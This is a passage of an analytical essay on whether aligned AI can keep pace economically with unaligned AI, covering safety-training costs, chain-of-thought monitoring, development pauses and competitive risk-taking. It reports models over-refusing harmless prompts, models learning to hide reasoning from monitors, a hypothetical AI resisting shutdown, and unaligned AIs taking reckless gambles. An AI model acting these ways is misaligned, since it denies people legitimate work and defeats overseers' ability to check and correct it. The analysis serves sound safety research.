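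In this experiment, safety training imposed a large performance tax. Before this training, the model averaged 63.4% on the reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60% of the harmful prompts. Training on short refusals cut harmful answers to under 1%, but the reasoning average fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason at length. Training on refusals with long reasoning lowered the average only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 31% of the time. The development tax was trivial, since training took ten minutes with short refusals and fifteen with long ones on eight graphics processors.

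Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss depended partly on who had written the examples. When they trained another model on refusals from a closely related model, it lost only one point on the science questions, but it also became only slightly safer. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also attributed the loss to the training method. The first few words of a model's answer largely determine whether it complies or refuses. Ordinary training on example answers gives every word equal weight, so it also changes much that is unrelated to refusing. Fu and colleagues instead had the model write its own answers and corrected it word by word, using a frozen copy of itself that had safety instructions. This improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning, especially in small models.

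Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, removed the conflict more directly. At each step of training, they calculated the direction in which to change the parameters to improve safety, s, and the direction that would improve reasoning, r. If the two directions partly oppose each other, so that their inner product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) r

This method removes the part of the safety step that would make reasoning worse and keeps the rest. The guarantee that reasoning won't get worse is exact only for very small steps, so some loss can still build up over a long training run.

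The table shows average reasoning scores before and after safety training. The two teams used different sets of tests, so one team's scores cannot be compared with the other's.

| Safety training | Parameters | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 32 billion | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, refusals with long working | 32 billion | 63.4 | 56.3 |
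| Sun and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The small gains in the last column are not good evidence that safety training improves reasoning. One of the five tests behind these averages is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and solving one more of them raises the average by 0.67 points, which is more than the 14-billion-parameter model's entire gain of 0.49. But a loss as large as the one Huang and colleagues found would be obvious, and there is no sign of one. Sun and colleagues also trained a model with 671 billion parameters, which lost 1.3 points on a broad test of knowledge.

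Alignment training can also make a model refuse work it should do, which reasoning scores don't measure. Sun and colleagues tested this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of them, and the version with the best safety scores refused 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training cut the rate to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. These prompts are deliberately confusing, so the model would refuse less often in ordinary work, but each time it wrongly refuses, it leaves undone work that a less cautious rival could have completed.

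Other recent results vary with the method and the model. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that two older methods lowered one small model's reasoning score by 5.51 and 2.76 points, while a newer method left a larger model 0.05 points above its starting score. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), scores on an image-reasoning test fell 17.5% with a standard method and 2.1% with the new one. *ReSI* (2026) found that scores on hard science questions held steady or rose in three of four models but fell in the fourth. Two of the four also became more willing to answer harmless prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

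The performance loss from refusal training looks mostly like a one-off research problem. Early methods greatly reduced performance, researchers partly worked out why, and any developer can now use the improved methods.

Alignment can even make a model more useful. Leike reports that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because the raw model wasn't trained to help them. This result is a poor guide to competition with unaligned AI, because the rival that threatens the aligned side's share would be a capable system pursuing its own goals, not a raw model that lacks direction.

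The refusal experiments have a similar limitation. A model can refuse every harmful request and still have goals its makers did not intend, so any performance lost by teaching refusals isn't a measure of what would be lost by making sure that an AI works for people. The experiments also compare two versions of a model on the same tests, which cannot show how much more slowly an economy run by aligned AI would grow than one run by unaligned AI. Small differences could build up over many generations of machines, or they could disappear because something else was limiting growth.

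### The cost of monitoring

Developers who are unsure of a model's goals can monitor what it does, but they have to keep paying for the monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In almost every setting tested, these monitors caught far more than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers.

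Larger models can do more of their thinking internally, where a monitor cannot read it. To measure how this affects monitoring, the OpenAI researchers trained models with up to a hundredfold difference in the computing used for initial training. They ran each model at several levels of effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor at equal ability. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. But a developer who chooses the small model for this reason has to either use more computing for each answer or, for the same computing, accept slightly lower ability. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once and measured ability on mathematics, science and coding problems much like those in training, so the tax could be different for other work.

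By August 2026, OpenAI could estimate how much computing monitoring takes in practice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. Detectors that need little computing check a model's internal activity at every small unit of text it produces, and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that need more.

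Suppose alignment made all of the aligned side's machine work 20% more expensive indefinitely, while its rival bore no such expense. The aligned side's machines would yield about 83% as much for the same spending, and its growth would fall from 20% a year to about 15.8%. This cut of roughly a fifth would be enough to reduce its share from 99% to about half by the time its rival had grown two billion times.

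This calculation probably exaggerates the danger. OpenAI applies this monitoring to its more capable models when they use tools, and a mine or a chip factory has many costs that monitoring does not increase. An unaligned AI that hands work to other AI systems also has to check that they are doing what it wants, and a cost that both sides pay equally doesn't make one grow faster than the other.

The percentage could also change as models improve. OpenAI expects AI to take over most security work soon, which would let safeguards keep up with the models' abilities. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki thinks chains of thought are becoming less reliable for monitoring, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down. He expects confidence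 in monitoring, more than capability, to set the pace of AI progress. If he is right, the aligned side could grow only as fast as it learned to check its own systems, while a rival that didn't care about checking wouldn't have that limit.

### A delay can be a lag or a slower cycle

Safety work also takes time. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and in August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two more delays, one to a single training run and one that recurs with every new frontier model.

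The single delay is to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

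The six-week delay probably slows AI progress by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reports the group's modelling in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

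The difference between these figures matters a lot if growth is fast. Suppose the aligned side starts ahead by 99 to 1 and its rival doubles every month. A pause in the aligned side's growth would reduce its lead once, to about 38 to 1 if the pause lasted six weeks or about 94 to 1 if it lasted two or three days.

OpenAI's records show that work can shift to other models when one is restricted. In August 2026 the company moved a new model, Astra, into more secure computing environments. The Next Web reports that the number of graphics processors assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% the following week, while growth in the use of other models offset about 85% of that decline. Astra might have done the work better than the models that replaced it, so the lost value may not have been small. Still, the shift suggests that counting all the restricted work as lost overstates the loss.

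Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Suppose a new generation would otherwise arrive every 120 days. If all such research stopped for the 14 days, each cycle would take 134 days, and the pace would fall by about 10%. If the economy's growth slowed in the same proportion, an aligned side that began with a 99% share would have about 91% after its rival had grown two billion times.

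That is an upper limit, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days in total and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. They explain that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland's median estimates are that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

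Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models remain. Six full waits would total 84 days, so a total delay of 37 days would mean losing less than half of that time. The cycle would then slow by about 5%, and the aligned side in the illustration would keep about 97%.

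A wait of fixed length slows development by a larger percentage as development speeds up. If a new generation took only 30 days, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by up to 32%, and the aligned side's share could fall to about 10%. The aligned side would then have a strong reason to shorten the wait when its systems were changing fastest and were hardest to check.

Alignment might also need far more time than any of these delays provides. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. If the aligned side stood still for five years while its rival doubled every year, a 99-to-1 lead would shrink to about 3 to 1. Lifland wants an international agreement to slow everyone down. This would prevent such a loss among the developers it covered, but it would not slow an unaligned AI that ignored it.

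The delays of 2026 also don't show how aligned AI competes with unaligned AI, because Anthropic's nearest competitors are trying to align their models too. If a cautious company falls behind a careless one, people lose share only if the careless company's AI turns out to be unaligned, or if someone builds unaligned AI with what it has learned.

### Whether deference makes an AI fall behind

Leaving people in control could be a handicap even if training an aligned AI took no extra resources. Wei Dai doubted that a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, could compete. Dai argued that an AI that defers to its users' wishes will also act on their mistakes, and so do worse than an AI that understood their goals and planned for them with superhuman skill. Unaligned AIs could also exploit those mistakes. This disadvantage would recur with every decision and could slow growth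 indefinitely.

Christiano's reply that users can ask for flexible influence did not satisfy Dai, because Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes. In one example, an AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday or a particular bug fixed, and it doesn't pursue very different short-term aims to serve the user's long-term values. Dai suspected that Christiano relied on narrow wishes to argue that the AI was safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete.

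Christiano answered that the narrow examples described steps in training, which he never intended to produce an AI more capable than its overseer. Developers would train the AI that people actually use to imitate an even smarter AI system, or to learn that system's values. The smarter system's judgement of which resources are worth having would reflect everything an unaligned AI knows about this. A user who had no idea which technology would be valuable in thirty years would not pass that ignorance on to the AI.

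Christiano also said that by preferences he meant what people would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say now. Deferring to these preferences puts an AI at less of a disadvantage, since it need not copy a mistake that its user would regret. Dai worried that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist when the user tried to switch it off. Christiano replied that the user's preferences include wanting the AI to be corrigible, and that even "remain in control" has to be interpreted as the user would interpret it on reflection.

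Dai thought Christiano's position made most sense if people only had to evaluate an AI's actions, with help from other AI systems, and did not have to understand them fully. The aligned side could then use plans that its people could not fully understand. Christiano said he did not use "evaluate" and "understand" in this way, so the distinction is better read as Dai's attempt to repair the argument than as Christiano's own view.

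Christiano has a good answer to the claim that an aligned AI must be as ignorant as its users, but a weaker one to the problem that checking takes time. People who review every important decision slow their AI down, and in Sytsma's simulations, keeping people in every process lowered annual growth by several percentage points. They can reduce the slowdown by reviewing less and relying more on the AI's prediction of what they would want, but then a wrong prediction does more harm before anyone notices.

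Company owners accept a similar bargain. They leave most decisions to managers and keep the right to dismiss them, and many such companies compete well. But owners can usually tell from the accounts whether a company is making money for them, whereas Christiano himself says the user of a very capable AI may be unable to tell whether they are in control.

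## Spending on the present, scruples and the care of human beings

The aligned side might grow more slowly than its rival even if aligning AI took no extra computing or time and didn't reduce its performance, and even if people could stay in control without slowing it down. This is because people want things that use up resources, and they object to some profitable ways of getting resources. In *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the competitive disadvantage of aligning an AI with a goal from the disadvantage of pursuing the goal itself. Alignment research can reduce only the first.

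Carlsmith's example is a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith expects that machines will eventually outdo people at almost every kind of labour, but that alone would not make human values uncompetitive, since a machine can guard the children too. But the children still need food, and the parent may forbid the guard from doing certain things. A rival with no children and no such rules can put everything it earns into earning more.

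He lists several advantages a rival might gain from its values. It may be willing to lie and steal, or not care about the suffering and danger its methods cause. It has no frail human bodies to protect. It may act while a more reflective agent is still thinking, or hold values that are easier to persuade others to adopt. It may also save money by not checking whether its successors still share its values. If their values drift, its original goal suffers, but people benefit only if the successors happen to grow more slowly or care about people.

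### When saving less is a one-off loss

Christiano lists "other preferences" as one way strategy-stealing could fail. In his example, people with 99% of resources spend only a tenth of them on influencing the future, while an AI with the other 1% spends everything, so the AI gets about 9% of the influence. Christiano calls the AI's gain a one-time advantage, but it can also recur every year.

Suppose each side's growth rate is the fraction of its income that it saves, multiplied by a 10% return. The rival saves everything and grows at 10% a year. The table shows what happens to an aligned side that starts ahead by 99 to 1 and saves a constant fraction of its income.

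| Fraction of income saved | Growth rate | Years to parity | Share when the rival has grown two billion times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9% | 460 | 92% |
| 50% | 5% | 92 | 0.2% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 61 | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1% | 51 | 0.00004% |

The rival needs about 214 years to grow that much and fill the solar system. By then, a side that saves 90% of its income still has most of the total, while one that saves a quarter, roughly what the world economy invests today, has almost none of it.

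But people can avoid this without spending any less at the start. With 99 units, a 10% return and a saving rate of 90%, they spend 0.99 units in the first year. They could instead put 9.9 units into a fund, live on its return, and reinvest everything the other 89.1 units earn. They would spend the same 0.99 units every year, the rest of their wealth would grow as fast as the rival's, and their share would settle at 98.9%. The loss happens only once because their spending does not rise with their wealth.

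Spending can even rise, so long as it rises more slowly than the return. If people spend c in the first year and increase this at a rate n, while investments return r, the fund they need is

c / (r − n)

Spending that starts at 0.99 units and rises 5% a year takes 19.8 units to fund, which leaves a final share of 98.8%. If it rises 9% a year, it takes all 99 units, which is why people who always save 90% of their income eventually lose nearly all of their share if growth has no limit. A much higher starting level of spending reduces the final share but need not be ruinous. If people began by spending three-quarters of their income and then kept that amount fixed, they would end with a 96% share.

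This plan fits Christiano's suggestion to treat human preferences as a mixture and count only the part that concerns the long term. If a tenth of human wealth belongs to people who save everything, those 9.9 units grow as fast as the rival's wealth, and the human share never falls below about 91%. However, almost all human wealth eventually belongs to those savers, unless a majority taxes them, as Christiano notes it might. If people own their wealth jointly and spend a fixed fraction of the income every year, all of it grows more slowly than the rival's.

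People might save more once they saw that shares mattered. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour. Richer households get more of the AI labour when it arrives. In one version, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and in others the division is closer to winner-take-all. Each household therefore has a reason to save to get ahead of its neighbours, but much less reason to save on behalf of humanity, because its savings hardly change the human share.

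### Patience and wealth in economic theory

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on consumption at any future date and in any circumstances. They proved that only discount factors and beliefs determine whether a consumer's wealth lasts or dwindles to nothing. A discount factor, β, measures patience. Someone with a β of 0.98 counts satisfaction a year from now as 98% as important as satisfaction today.

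Their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) combines the two influences in a survival index:

log β − Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each event, q is the probability the consumer assigns to it, and the sum runs over all events. The sum is zero if the consumer's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the economy eventually vanishes. Patience can make up for mistakes. Believing that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time lowers the index by about 0.02, as much as reducing the discount factor by 2%.

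In the survey's simplest example, each consumer spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every period, where β is their discount factor, and invests the rest. If both sides have correct beliefs, the ratio of the aligned side's wealth to its rival's is multiplied each year by the aligned side's β divided by the rival's. If β is 0.98 for the aligned side and 0.99 for its rival, a lead of 99 to 1 shrinks to parity in about 450 years. The impatient side loses its share by selling claims on the future for more consumption now, and it prefers each of these trades to keeping what it has.

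The theorem assumes that total consumption stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley (2010) point out in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that the result can fail if consumption grows too quickly. It then also matters how fast extra consumption loses its value. Suppose people and an AI are equally patient and well informed, and total consumption grows at 20% a year. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more unit to a quarter, but doubling the AI's cuts it only to half. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save now. By the survey's formula, while the AI's share is still small, its consumption grows at 40% a year and theirs at 20%. Rapid growth could therefore erode the human share even if people cared about the future as much as the AI did.

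Incomplete markets can also change who survives. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two traders can buy only one asset. One knows that it doubles their money each period, while the other wrongly expects it to triple and so saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the first has less than 2% of the total. With a wider choice of assets, the better-informed trader could have bet against the other's mistake. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that an AI could outgrow its rivals by being too optimistic about growth.

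Two rivals in a standoff might not trade at all, and neither could easily collect a debt from the other. The impatient side then cannot borrow against its future income, so its consumption need not dwindle and may rise for as long as there is room to grow. Its share still falls if it reinvests less at the same return, because the saving calculation above does not depend on trade. But without a shared market, the two sides may earn different returns. Patience alone then no longer decides the outcome, since an impatient side with better technology could outgrow a patient one.

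### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith's most worrying case is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips must eventually stop expanding and make them, so it would not want to waste a galaxy's worth of metal. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. People and the paperclip-maker would both benefit from an agreement to burn less, but the locust would not, because it wants to burn resources.

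Burning more to travel faster saves less time as speeds approach the speed of light. If the aligned side travels at 99% of that speed, a locust can reach a galaxy 100 million light years away at most about a million years earlier. If the aligned side travels at 99.9999%, the locust can arrive at most a century earlier. A century could still be decisive if the first to arrive can hold the whole galaxy, but launching a century earlier would give the same advantage.

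How much a locust could take also depends on whether owners can defend what they have. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. In a stable deterrence standoff, locusts mainly threaten unclaimed territory.

Researchers also disagree about whether such values would arise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals seek power because their ancestors had to compete for resources, and that nothing in how developers train and select AI would produce the same desire. But Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection because models vary through training, spread when people deploy and copy them, and compete for computing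 and money. Models that attract more resources become more common, even if none wants to reproduce. Carlsmith similarly thinks that an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that treats it as a means.

When an audience member asked whether his asymmetries always favoured bad values, Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose whichever rival values would beat good ones. A real rival might have scruples of its own, or something fragile to protect. This is a fair objection to treating locusts as the typical unaligned AI, but an unaligned AI doesn't have to be that extreme to grow faster than an aligned one. An AI that wants paperclips in the distant future has good reason to save nearly all its income until then. If there are several unaligned AIs with different values, the fastest-growing one eventually owns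 most of their combined resources, even if it started as the smallest.

### Which scruples slow growth

A scruple slows growth only if it rules out something productive. Theft and fraud mostly move resources from one owner to another. Within the aligned side, they add nothing to the total and force everyone to spend more on locks, audits and lawyers. Stealing from the unaligned side could increase the aligned side's share, but deterrence is supposed to prevent large thefts. Honesty may therefore slow the aligned side's growth only a little, or even speed it up.

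Other scruples do limit production. People might refuse to run AI workers that suffer, to mine a place where someone lives, or to force owners to sell land that a factory needs. Before the solar system was full, the aligned side would lose little of its share if its return fell from 10% to 9.5%, but most of it if its return fell to 7%. Carlsmith does not estimate how large the effect of these scruples would be.

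Laws can impose some of these limits on both sides. An unaligned AI that does business in human countries has to obey their courts or hide what it does. But in a standoff, the AI may control territory where no court can enforce the law. Only the aligned side would then have to wait for permits or compensate neighbours.

Many people think decent societies have outperformed brutal ones so far, but this may not continue. Carlsmith warns that the evidence covers only about a century and a small part of the range of possible political arrangements. It also comes from economies that depended on human workers, who may have invented and produced more because they were free. If machines do the work, treating people well may no longer make an economy more productive, although it would matter just as much to the people themselves.

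### Feeding and protecting people

Keeping people alive and comfortable could come to take only a tiny share of the economy. If the economy used the Sun's whole output, a ten-billionth of that output could give everyone alive today a thousand times as much energy as they have now. This reply fails if the population or its demands keep growing as fast as the economy, because human needs would then never become a small part of it.

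Protecting people could slow growth much more early on, while most industry is still on Earth. Machines can work in heat and bad air that would kill people, but an aligned side has to limit pollution and leave land for farms and homes. Suppose this halves its growth rate until its rival has grown a thousandfold, after which both move into space and grow equally fast. A lead of 99 to 1 would fall to about 3 to 1 and stay there, leaving the aligned side with roughly 76% of the total. Even a temporary slowdown can therefore cause a serious loss of share if it lasts through a period of rapid growth.

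Protection against attack may not get cheaper in the same way, because a larger rival can pose a larger threat. Both sides need weapons to deter each other, but only the side that looks after people has to guard them against plagues and poisoned food. Suppose this extra protection costs as much each year as the rival's entire income, and both sides earn a 10% return and reinvest whatever is left. At first, protection takes only about 1% of the aligned side's income, and its odds, which start at 99 to 1, fall by 0.1 a year. At that rate, the two sides reach parity after 980 years. Protection takes a larger share of the aligned side's income as its lead shrinks, reaching a tenth when the odds are 10 to 1.

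Christiano mentions putting people into storage and reviving them when it is safe, as an extreme way to save on protection. He thinks this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary.

If many AIs share the job of looking after people, those that care most may lose resources to the others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers AIs that all value human welfare, but to different degrees. Each would rather another AI provided the help, and in equilibrium an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The most caring AIs would then have the least left to reinvest. Even among aligned AIs, resources could gradually pass to those that do little for people, unless the owners shared the expense.

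### What can wait

Much of what people want from the distant future can wait. Someone who wants billions of flourishing worlds can reinvest first and build the worlds later. A machine sent to another star can build more machines while there is unclaimed territory to reach, and carry an instruction, which adds almost nothing to its weight, to start making homes afterwards. During the expansion, the aligned side would do the same things as an AI that only wanted to make paperclips, so it need not fall behind.

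People alive today would never enjoy medicine or comfort if they postponed them for the two centuries it takes to fill the solar system. As the fund calculation shows, they can pay for a good life now and still postpone most of their other spending, but each generation has to resist spending more as its wealth grows. A side in effect becomes a locust if it always finds a reason to expand a little longer and never builds the worlds.

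### Whether being trustworthy pays

Scruples can also attract partners. Investors ask for less security from a borrower who keeps promises, and customers spend less on checking an honest seller's goods. Such trust might make up for some of what an aligned side loses through its scruples.

Lo and Zhao model a related advantage for AI systems that help people. In their model, AIs can spend some of their resources serving people or spend everything on copying themselves. Serving people slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But AIs that share software and infrastructure can all fail at once, and people may then restore the ones that have helped them. A lineage in which some AIs serve people can therefore grow faster in the long run than one in which none do.

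This works only if people can tell which AIs have helped and the AIs still need people in order to recover. If people's accuracy in choosing which AIs to restore falls below a certain level, selection favours AIs that give no help. The same happens if AIs become good enough at restoring themselves, even when people choose perfectly. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour AIs that give some help, but too little for people to survive. An unaligned AI in a standoff already has its own factories and defences, so a promise of human help after a breakdown gives it little reason to serve people.

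Humans would be in a stronger bargaining position if they had several possible AI partners. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, AIs that compete to work with people keep raising the share they offer until the winner does no better than it would without a deal. But copies of the same model may bargain together instead of competing, and in the paper's illustrative scenario, selection among AI variants ends the mutual benefit sooner.

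An unaligned AI can also keep its promises whenever a good reputation is worth more to it than cheating. It may then attract the same partners on the same terms as an aligned AI, and still break its word when the gain is large enough. Being trustworthy gives the aligned side a lasting advantage only if partners can tell that it would keep its word even when it could gain that much by breaking it.

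## Risks that only one side will take

An unaligned AI might also gain share by accepting dangers that people refuse, which Christiano calls recklessness in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He points out that an agent that doesn't care whether the world survives has productive but dangerous options that more cautious agents cannot copy. For instance, it could release self-replicating machines after hardly any testing and have a year's head start on anyone who tested them properly.

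Christiano doesn't think this is a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone, but he doubts they are so few that accidents are the greater danger. He adds that this depends on current technology and could change.

His argument is a reason to think that reckless agents add little to the total risk of human extinction, but could still gain share. A gamble that can ruin only the gambler doesn't add to that risk, yet it affects what each side ends up owning. In a standoff, deterrence discourages agents that want to survive from trying to kill everyone, but it doesn't prevent accidents. If deterrence works, accidents make up a larger part of the remaining danger than they otherwise would.

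How much a side gains from being reckless depends on who would suffer if its gambles failed, and on whether they would fail one at a time or all together.

### Why the boldest bettor usually falls behind

Taking more risk does not always produce faster growth. Suppose a fair coin adds 80% to a bettor's stake if it lands heads and removes 50% if it lands tails. The average gain is 15% a round, but over many rounds the typical bettor who stakes everything every time loses about 5% a round. This is because heads and tails come up about equally often, and a head and a tail together multiply the bettor's money by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

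If the bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time, it typically grows each round by a factor of

√((1 + 0.8f) × (1 − 0.5f))

This is largest when f is 37.5%. Investors call this the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the general rule in 1956.

| Fraction of wealth staked | Average gain per round | Typical gain per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 37.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
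| 75% | 11.3% | 0% |
| 100% | 15% | −5.1% |

Very cautious and very bold bettors both fall behind a Kelly bettor. A cautious bettor who stakes a tenth of their wealth and starts with 99 times a Kelly bettor's wealth will typically lose that lead in about 316 rounds. Anyone who stakes more than three-quarters of their wealth would typically do better not to bet at all.

The average is misleading because a few lucky bettors account for most of it. After 100 rounds of staking everything, average wealth is more than a million times the starting amount, but the typical bettor has about half a percent of their money left. Over half of the average comes from people who get at least 78 heads, which happens to only about one bettor in 126 million. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes the same pattern for a coin that adds 50% or removes 40%. Peters and Gell-Mann use that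 coin in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) to argue that people should judge a repeated gamble by how their wealth grows over time. The average over many bettors matters to someone who can share winnings with them, but a person who bets alone gets only one sequence of tosses.

According to *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019), Breiman proved in 1961 that a Kelly bettor will, with probability 1, eventually outperform anyone with an essentially different strategy, by a factor that grows exponentially. The advantage can show up fairly soon. If a Kelly bettor and someone who stakes everything start with equal wealth and bet on the same 100 tosses, the Kelly bettor finishes ahead more than 97% of the time.

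Staking everything doesn't raise the expected ratio of a bettor's wealth to a Kelly bettor's. Heads multiplies that ratio by 1.8/1.3, or about 1.38, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.8125, or about 0.62. These factors average exactly 1. To raise its expected ratio to the aligned side, a reckless AI therefore needs bets that the aligned side cannot or will not take, or takes in the wrong amounts.

Spreading risk can make bold bets worth taking. If two people stake everything on separate coin flips and split the total equally after each round, their wealth typically grows by 4.5% a round. With ten people, it grows by about 13%. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) finds that this kind of sharing lets groups grow in a wider range of games, which is especially useful when they aren't sure which game they are playing. A reckless AI could divide its resources among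 many independent projects, but an aligned side with 99% of resources could fund far more of them. The aligned side could therefore easily copy this strategy, as long as a failed project means losing machines rather than lives.

### When a gamble can ruin only the gambler

Suppose the unaligned side starts with 1% of resources and grows by 10% a year, while the aligned side grows by 5%. The unaligned side's methods carry a 2% chance each year of destroying everything it owns, but they cannot harm the aligned side.

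The unaligned side's chance of lasting 100 years is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%. If it lasts, it has grown about 105 times as much as its rival and holds about half of the total. In the other 87% of cases it has nothing, so its expected share is 13% of a half, or a little under 7%.

An AI could want to take this gamble even if it cared a lot about surviving. If it values resources in proportion to its share, a 13% chance of half the total is much better than keeping 1% for certain. The aligned side has less reason to gamble because it already holds 99% and can gain at most one percentage point.

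Research on investment supports the idea that starting size matters. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017) find that for investors who want to maximize relative wealth, the Kelly rule is optimal only under certain conditions, and how far they should depart from it depends heavily on their starting share. *against much financial risk tolerance* argues similarly that donors who supply a small part of a cause's funding have more reason to take risks that other donors don't share, such as investing in start-ups. A commenter objects that small donors together make up the whole, so they have no reason to behave differently from large ones.

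The same objection applies to Christiano's division of humanity into 99 groups, each the size of the unaligned AI. Each group could take the AI's gamble independently. All 100 parties would then be in the same position, and the aligned side would keep an expected share of 99%. But about 86 of its 99 groups would lose everything within the century. People might accept such losses among mining companies run by machines, but not among countries.

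The aligned side could instead limit how much it puts at risk. If it could keep part of its resources safe from the dangerous methods, it would maximize its typical growth by committing a little over half of its resources to those methods each year, which would raise that growth from about 5% a year to 6%. This would offset some of its disadvantage, but dangerous industry would have to be well separated from where people live.

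The unaligned side also has to know when to stop taking risks. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Beckstead and Thomas describes a person with one year to live who can buy tickets, each with a 99.9% chance of multiplying their remaining life by ten and a 0.1% chance of killing them immediately. Each extra ticket raises their expected years of life, but someone who buys 5,000 has less than a 1% chance of surviving.

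A share cannot exceed 100%, so an AI that wants the largest expected share has a reason to stop taking the extra risk at some point. In the example, it should take the 2% risk until it holds about 56% of the total, which takes about 104 years if it survives, and then be as careful as its rival. If it continued until it had grown two-billion-fold and filled the solar system, it would need about 225 years and have only a 1% chance of surviving. Its expected share would be back to about 1%, where it started.

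### Many reckless agents

Many independent agents would give the unaligned side much steadier growth. Suppose 1,000 agents divide its 1% equally, and each grows by 10% a year with an independent 2% chance of ruin each year. About 2% fail each year, so their combined resources grow by about 7.8%. After 100 years, roughly 133 remain, with about 12% of the world's resources. If the survivors keep splitting so that there are always many agents, they match the aligned side's resources after about 175 years.

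The 1,000 agents grow steadily only if their failures are independent. If they all run the same software, a single flaw could ruin them all. Correlated failures would help people, as in Lo and Zhao's model, though here because they would make the reckless side more likely to lose everything at once.

But a disaster for one unaligned AI does not always help people. Suppose the danger is that it deploys an untested successor, which takes over its resources and pursues some other goal. The original AI would lose everything, but unless the successor served people, an unaligned AI would still control the resources. The unaligned side would then almost certainly hold about half of the total after 100 years, because the 2% risk would only change which unaligned AI owned that half.

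### When a disaster would destroy both sides

Suppose instead that the unaligned side's methods have a 2% chance each year of destroying everyone. The aligned side then faces the same danger but doesn't get the faster growth. There is an 87% chance that nobody survives the century, and if the world survives, the aligned side's share has still fallen to about half. Counting a destroyed world as zero, the aligned side's expected share is about 6%, compared with 93% when the risky methods could destroy only the unaligned side.

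The unaligned side has a 13% chance of holding half of everything whether or not the aligned side would die with it, so its expected share is the same. An AI that cared only about its own share would therefore have no reason to prefer the version that spared people.

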